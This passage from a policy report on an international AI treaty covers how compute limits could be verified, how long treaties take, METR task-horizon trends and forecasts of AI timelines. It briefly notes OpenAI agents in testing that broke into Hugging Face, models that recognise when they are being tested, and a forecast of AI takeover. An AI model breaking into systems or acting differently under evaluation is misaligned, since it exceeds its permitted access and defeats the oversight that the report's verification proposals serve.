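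| Bengio's licences | Training or deployment without a licence | Independent experts judge safety; licensing body not specified | Not specified |
| Amodei's request to the Council | AI for biological weapons | States, using shared tests | Not specified |
| Altman's forum | Access for those who do not follow its standards | A US-led group of governments and experts | Presumably loss of access |
| Red Lines call | Whatever limits governments choose | Governments | "Robust" enforcement, not defined |
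| MIRI's draft treaty | Training above 10²⁴ operations; approval needed from 10²² | A council led by the United States and China | Sanctions, then disruption of the work |

### How many chips a large training run needs

Several of these designs depend on measuring training compute, and so on knowing who has enough chips to exceed a limit. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds, on chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second:

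chips needed = 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7,776,000) ≈ 32,000

If better methods cut the computing power needed by two-thirds each year, a developer could get the same result two years later with a ninth of the chips, or about 3,600.

The assumed speed is about 40 per cent of the maximum for Nvidia's H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022. Nvidia's newer B200 is more than twice as fast at the same numerical precision, so about 14,000 B200s could complete the same run. With less precise arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation, which Scher and colleagues assume when they estimate costs, the number falls to roughly 5,700. Inspectors would therefore have to measure computing capacity, usually in "H100-equivalents", and not just count chips. The assumed size of the run is also out of date. The research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 in 2025, which would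 take some 160,000 H100s for 90 days.

The threefold yearly gain comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024), which found that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. After two years, the developer in the example might therefore need anywhere from about 1,150 to 9,800 chips. Amodei guessed in January 2025 that the gain was nearer fourfold a year, which would mean 2,000 chips. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) argued that much of the gain appears only in large models and that small ones have improved far more slowly. If so, small groups of chips will become dangerous later than the simple calculation implies.

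### Finding the chips

Verification would start with a register of advanced AI chips. Very few companies make them, so inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and follow it through every sale. Chips already in use are harder to find. Scher and colleagues would combine compulsory reports from owners with supply-chain records, electricity use, intelligence and surprise inspections. They doubt that a voluntary register would work, because the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips. Governments already use most of these methods for other purposes, but no international body has combined them for AI chips.

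MIRI's draft would let people keep up to 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside monitored buildings. At the speed in the example, 16 chips would take almost five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. That margin is sensible today, but it would shrink quickly if training methods kept improving, which is one reason the draft also restricts research.

The register looks manageable because two governments, the United States and China, could cover nine-tenths of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers. The Panel estimates their shares at 75 and 15 per cent (Tanner and colleagues). However, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025), which found the same shares, covered only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. The tenth outside the two countries could also be large. If the 500 machines together held the equivalent of a million H100s,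 it would amount to 100,000, enough for three of the example's training runs at once.

The next step is to monitor the data centers. With their servers and cooling, 32,000 H100 chips would draw roughly 45 megawatts, as much as 35,000 American homes. Satellites can already photograph a site of that size and its cooling equipment, and utilities already know how much power it uses. A site with 3,600 chips would need only about 5 megawatts, which a factory could use without attracting much attention.

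### Checking what the chips are doing

A data centre can use the same chips to answer customers' questions or to train a new model, and the building looks much the same from outside. The operator would therefore declare which models, data and code it had run, and inspectors would test the declaration. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe three technical ways to do this:

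1. Security features inside each chip could keep a record of its work.
2. Network taps could intercept the data that chips send one another, and show whether it matched the declared work.
3. Sensors could measure electricity use and other physical signs, to check that the declared work accounted for everything the chips had done. Inspectors would also rerun random parts of that work on a small set of computers that both sides had vetted.

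The accounting resembles a plutonium balance. A site with 32,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. If the operator declared 9 × 10²⁵ for serving customers, the missing 10²⁵ could be idle time or ten training runs at MIRI's limit. An error of 1 per cent would be 10²⁴ operations, enough for one such run. Inspectors at a very large data centre would therefore face the same problem as those at a large plutonium plant, and would need more than one method.

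Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says a country could probably fake its power and network readings if inspectors had only limited access. It suggests giving inspectors temporary access to the code, so they could take readings while approved programs ran and train software to recognise the patterns. After that, they would need to see the code again only if the readings stopped matching those patterns.

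This equipment is not ready for use between rivals. Some chips already have relevant security features, such as a check for altered startup software. But Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around both the chip features and the external devices until engineers do much more work. Engineers still need to develop tamper-proof enclosures, suitable taps and sensors, and tests that catch code written to fool a rerun. Manufacturers might also have to replace insecure chips, though operators could fit some of the external devices to existing chips.

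### Inspectors and whistleblowers

Checks that rely on people could start sooner than those that rely on most of these devices. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence as three further layers of verification, all with precedents in other fields. A secret project would need skilled people, and Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands could contribute to the restricted research. If many of them suddenly stopped publishing or moved to the same town, foreign intelligence agencies might notice.

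However, a whistleblower programme works only if somebody is willing to talk. A government could choose loyal staff and threaten their families, and an interviewer cannot reliably tell who is lying. Scher and colleagues would therefore also give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips at first, and relax this only when better devices existed.

Delangue suggested to the Security Council that companies should have to share full records of what their AI agents did, Xinhua reported. Those records could help investigators after an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face, but they would be little use for finding an undeclared training run.

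Even perfect verification would show only that a developer had followed the technical rule. Baker and colleagues stress that somebody must separately work out whether a model trained below a given limit, or with a low score on a given test, is safe. Judging safety is harder when models can recognise that they are being tested.

### Copied models, distillation and secret sites

A limit on training would not stop someone who steals a model's weights, because the thief would not need to train anything. Scher and colleagues accept this, and it is one reason they propose stopping before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once such a model existed, an agency would have to monitor training and also how people ran the model, which would be far more intrusive. A licensing body could at least refuse licences to developers with poor security. Neither measure would help with weights that a developer has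 already published.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, also weakens a limit on computing power. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its larger model, R1. One of them beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. By a rough estimate, the extra training took fewer than 10²² operations, so on its own it would have fallen below even MIRI's threshold for monitoring. A limit on the strongest models still limits what others can distil from them, because the copy is usually weaker than the original, but it does not stop existing abilities from spreading.

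A state might also build a secret site, as Iraq did for uranium. Scher and colleagues thought in late 2025 that large secret government AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but that this could change. A government would have to conceal the chip purchases, the electricity use and the staff, and a single mistake could expose the site. This argument is convincing for a site with 32,000 chips but much less so for one with 1,000. Baker and colleagues limit their claims to projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

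### Trade secrets and central power

Companies and governments will worry that inspectors could steal a model or learn how a rival trained it. Baker and colleagues propose devices that would analyse the data on site and tell inspectors only whether it matched the declaration. Both sides would examine the devices first. That could work, but spies would have a strong motive to tamper with a network tap, and nobody has yet tested the full system against a hostile state. In return, companies might be able to make sales that export controls now prevent, if Washington could verify how a foreign buyer used American chips.

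Abuse of power is a harder objection to answer. An agency that knows where all the advanced chips are, and can perhaps switch them off, could favour its most powerful members or help a government watch its critics. Baker and colleagues suggest monitoring only large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. Scher and colleagues reply that having no treaty would be worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This argument will persuade only those who think superintelligence is a realistic prospect.

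MIRI's design is more exposed to the objection than Trager's. Trager's organisation would only audit regulators, so it would control no chips and need to know little about individual researchers. The MIRI treaty would deny non-members chips that could lead to superintelligence, and two governments would run the council that set the limits. The draft allows the council to expand, and other countries could demand seats on it in return for opening their data centres to inspectors.

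## Whether binding rules could arrive in time

An international AI agency would need a founding treaty, and treaties have taken from three months to many years to negotiate and bring into force. The times in the table are measured from the first formal negotiating session, except for the NPT (the first American draft), the ICAO standard (the first technical review) and autonomous weapons (the first informal meeting of experts).

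| Rule | Talks opened | Talks to adoption | Adoption to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Notification Convention | July 1986 | 2 months | 1 month |
| Montreal Protocol | December 1986 | 9 months | 15 months |
| ICAO standard on aircraft in distress | January 2015 | 14 to 16 months | 2 to 4 months, but manufacturers had until January 2025 to comply |
| Council of Europe AI convention | April 2022 | 2 years 1 month | Not in force after 2 years 6 months |
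| Non-Proliferation Treaty | August 1965 | 2 years 10 months | 1 year 9 months |
| Pandemic Agreement | February 2022 | 3 years 3 months | Not in force after 1 year 6 months |
| Autonomous weapons | May 2014 | No agreement after 12 years 6 months | – |

Binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals really took seven years, because governments had begun work on the Montreal Protocol's parent treaty, the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, in January 1982. Two more recent environmental treaties took about as long. Talks on the Minamata Convention on mercury opened in June 2010 and it entered into force in August 2017. The High Seas Treaty had its first negotiating conference in September 2018 and entered into force in January 2026. Three cases are too few for a reliable average, but seven years is a reasonable first guess for a UN treaty negotiated without the pressure of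 a crisis.

A treaty can also stall after it is adopted. Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, after less than three years, but required 44 named countries to ratify it before it could take effect. Thirty years later, nine of those ratifications are still missing, including those of China and the United States. The drafters of an AI treaty may also want to require ratification by China and the United States, but this would let either country block the treaty indefinitely.

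### What the fast cases had in common

The quickest negotiations built on existing work. The Early Notification Convention drew on IAEA guidelines, the Montreal Protocol on the Vienna Convention, and the distress standard on a procedure that states had accepted in 1944. The Early Notification Convention needed the consent of only three governments to take effect, and the Montreal Protocol only eleven, provided that they accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

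A disaster or an alarming discovery helped in each case, but that is not enough. COVID-19 killed millions of people, and the Pandemic Agreement still stalled over how countries would share pathogen samples and vaccines. The Early Notification Convention, by contrast, required countries only to provide information.

The Montreal Protocol is the more useful precedent for AI because it required much more of industry. Developed countries had to halve their use of CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. In September 1986, three months before the talks began, an alliance of American companies that made and used CFCs publicly supported international limits. They expected controls at home and did not want foreign competitors to escape them. The protocol also banned trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and in 1990 the parties created a fund to help developing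 countries switch to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. American AI companies might support a treaty for the same reason as the CFC producers, but only if they believed Congress was about to regulate AI.

### The doubling of task length

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported in July that the length of certain software tasks that AI agents can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled people to do a large set of tasks in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is:

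chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *β* describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half, so *h* is the agent's "50 per cent time horizon". An agent with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing tasks that take a person two hours, and it usually finishes them several times faster than the person would.

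*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the doubling time at about seven months for models released since 2019. In January, METR (2026) repeated the calculation with more tasks and got 196 days for the whole period, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The faster end of the Panel's range therefore matches the trend since 2023, and the trend since 2024 was faster still.

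The growth over any period follows from the doubling time:

growth = 2^(months elapsed ÷ doubling time in months)

The Panel published its report about five months ago. Since then, the horizon would have grown by a factor of 1.6 if it doubles every seven months, or 2.4 if it doubles every four. Over two years, roughly the time the Council of Europe needed just to write its treaty, it would grow by a factor of 11 at the slower rate and 64 at the faster one. With a doubling time of 89 days, the factor would be almost 300.

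Extended over the seven years an ordinary UN treaty takes, the same calculation implies that an agent that can do a one-hour task today would be able to do tasks that take a person roughly two to a thousand working years. Both figures are too implausible to plan around, but the wide range shows the risk of drafting fixed technical limits for the 2030s.

### How much the trend can tell a regulator

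METR's tasks are tidier than most work. They come with full instructions, and a computer can usually check the answer. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR says agents do worse on messier tasks. It also warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because the set has too few tasks that long. METR added that warning in May 2026, along with a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

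Equal proportional increases in the time horizon are not equally difficult, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The growth rate seems more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, while a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. At the Panel's rates, that is five to eight months of progress.

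The more serious doubt is whether the horizons apply to real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths projected from benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projections for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam had to convert scores on a broader capability index into task lengths, but the conversion alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models).

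METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at work that calls for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

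Poor reliability limits AI agents' usefulness to businesses more than it limits their danger. A company can't hand its payroll to an agent that fails half the time, but a hacker can run the same agent again. Hacking is also closer to METR's tidy tasks than most office work is, because the attacker can tell at once whether the break-in worked.

### Forecasts from 2027 to 2050

The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, expects the shortest interval. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in November that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They put the chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent. Previously, even the most bullish of them gave only a 50 per cent chance that AI could replace the best researchers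 before 2029.

Their biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times), mostly because of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the estimate. The forecasters' most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up this large by November at less than 4 per cent. Either the model was badly wrong or the estimate is too high, and they chose to revise the model.

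Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher, under human supervision, by March 2028 (OpenAI, *Research acceleration*, 2026).

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave far later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Panelists estimated when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on other questions) said 2047. That milestone is broader than replacing AI researchers, and the panel answered in April and May, before METR's assessment. Forecasters like these have also tended to underestimate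 AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, with AI experts doing somewhat better.

If negotiations open in September 2027, when the General Assembly begins its review of the Dialogue, a treaty would take effect that December at the pace of the Early Notification Convention, in October 2029 at the pace of the Montreal Protocol, or in late 2034 at the pace of an ordinary UN treaty. All three dates would leave more than a decade to spare if the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is right, but only the first might be soon enough if the AI Futures Project is right. The Early Notification Convention, which set that fastest pace, only required governments to warn one another.

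Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that the dates when AI reaches new capabilities are the right deadline for rules. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they argue that people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects, because they take time to change how they work. Governments would then have longer to act than those dates imply. The argument is persuasive for effects that depend on adoption, such as changes to hospitals or the job market, but weaker for accidents during development. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing, so the break-in did not depend on customers adopting them.

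### Rules that change without a new treaty

Governments could negotiate a treaty slowly but design it so that later revisions are quick. The Montreal Protocol shows how much time this saves. In London in June 1990, its parties agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000. CFCs were already on the protocol's list, so this counted as an "adjustment", which bound every party about eight months later, in March 1991, without ratification. At the same meeting, the parties agreed to control several chemicals that were not yet on the list. That required an amendment, which took effect more than two years later, in August 1992, and only for the countries that had ratified it.

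The two-thirds majority for an adjustment must include most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. The parties have always reached consensus, but the possibility of a vote makes it harder for one government to hold out. The drawback is that a state consents in advance to limits it has not seen, and if it loses a vote it must comply or leave.

An AI treaty could put its training-compute limit in an annex of this kind. Lowering the limit would be an adjustment, while adding a new subject, such as models that copy themselves, would need an amendment. Even adjustments might lag behind better training methods. If these cut the computing power needed for a given result by two-thirds a year, developers would need about 40 per cent less by the end of a six-month wait for a new limit to take effect. The annex could instead lower the limit automatically each year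 unless the parties voted to stop.

Governments that won't accept majority votes may accept an opt-out procedure. Shipping offers a clearer before-and-after comparison than aviation. Under the 1960 version of the main treaty on ship safety, two-thirds of the parties had to accept each amendment, and none of the six sets of amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 entered into force. Under the 1974 version, an amendment takes effect on a set date unless enough parties object. After the attacks of September 2001, governments used this procedure to bring in a new security code for ships and ports, which they adopted in December 2002 and which was in force by July 2004.

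An amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objecting countries together own at least half of the world's merchant shipping. No single country has a fleet that large. But if an AI treaty counted computing power in the same way, the United States could block any change by itself, given its share of the largest AI supercomputers. Without such a rule, it could opt out of the change. So an opt-out procedure is fast mainly for rules that the leading AI powers don't oppose.

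States can also agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade governed much of the world's trade this way from 1948 to 1994 and never entered into force. The Early Notification Convention also allowed provisional application. The drawback is that a government can bind its country before its parliament has approved the treaty. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects energy investors, in 1994 and never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators nonetheless ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to shareholders of the oil company Yukos, largely because it had been applying the treaty provisionally. American presidents would struggle to promise much provisionally without Congress. A duty to report incidents is the best candidate for provisional application, since it would place little burden on governments and they could stop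 if the treaty failed.

### Triggers agreed in advance

A treaty could also set out now what governments must do if a certain danger appears later. For example, if independent testers found that a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, every government in the treaty would have to block the model's release until the developer fixed the problem. Governments that disagree about when such a model will arrive could still sign, because those that expect it in 2050 would expect to give up almost nothing until then.

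A trigger saves time, but it must be defined precisely. If a rule applied once agents could reliably do a week's work, Naam's comparison suggests that they could meet this condition on a benchmark while still 33 times behind on real work. At the Panel's doubling rates, a factor of 33 is 20 to 35 months of progress, so the choice of measure could move the trigger by that much. Each government would therefore argue for the measure that suited it.

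Tests also become less useful as AI systems approach the maximum score. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026, the Panel reported. If a treaty named a particular test, that test might be useless by the time the treaty entered into force. The treaty could name the danger and let a technical body choose the test, but governments would then have to trust that body with the most important decision. Forecasters have already moved away from time horizons for a similar reason. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which horizon, if any, would correspond to full automation of coding.

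### Buying time by slowing down

If the treaty can't be sped up, slowing AI development might still let it arrive in time. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making models behave as people intend). Smaller-scale research continues. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

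At that rate, it would take ten to fifteen such delays to gain a month. The estimate comes from a model that its makers have just had to revise, but one would expect a small effect when a single company postpones one training run while its rivals, and its own researchers, keep working. Anthropic might still use the six weeks well, since better protection for its model weights would be worth having even if the delay did not slow the field at all.

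Anthropic's delay resembles the isolated, unverifiable pauses that Guterres criticised in September, because no other company is required to match it and no outside inspector is checking it. Xinhua reported him as saying that if AI development should slow when the risks become too great, "we need more than good intentions".

Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause first and an international agreement afterwards. A joint pause would remove much of the fear of falling behind, but somebody would have to verify it. Inspectors could detect very large training runs much more easily than research on better methods. If Anthropic's delay gained so little time partly because research continued, then a pause on large training runs alone, the easiest kind to verify, would also gain the least time.

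The pause would also have to last as long as the negotiations. Three months might be enough to negotiate a treaty on incident reports, but agreeing to set up an agency with inspectors would more likely take years, and companies and investors would press governments throughout to end the pause early.

Countries without frontier developers would have reasons both to support and to oppose a long pause. Many fear that AI is moving so fast that they "may not be able to recover and to catch up", as Rein Tammsaar, one of the Geneva co-chairs, said in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). A pause at the frontier would give them time to catch up, but a permanent limit on training could leave the United States and China with the strongest models anyone was allowed to build.
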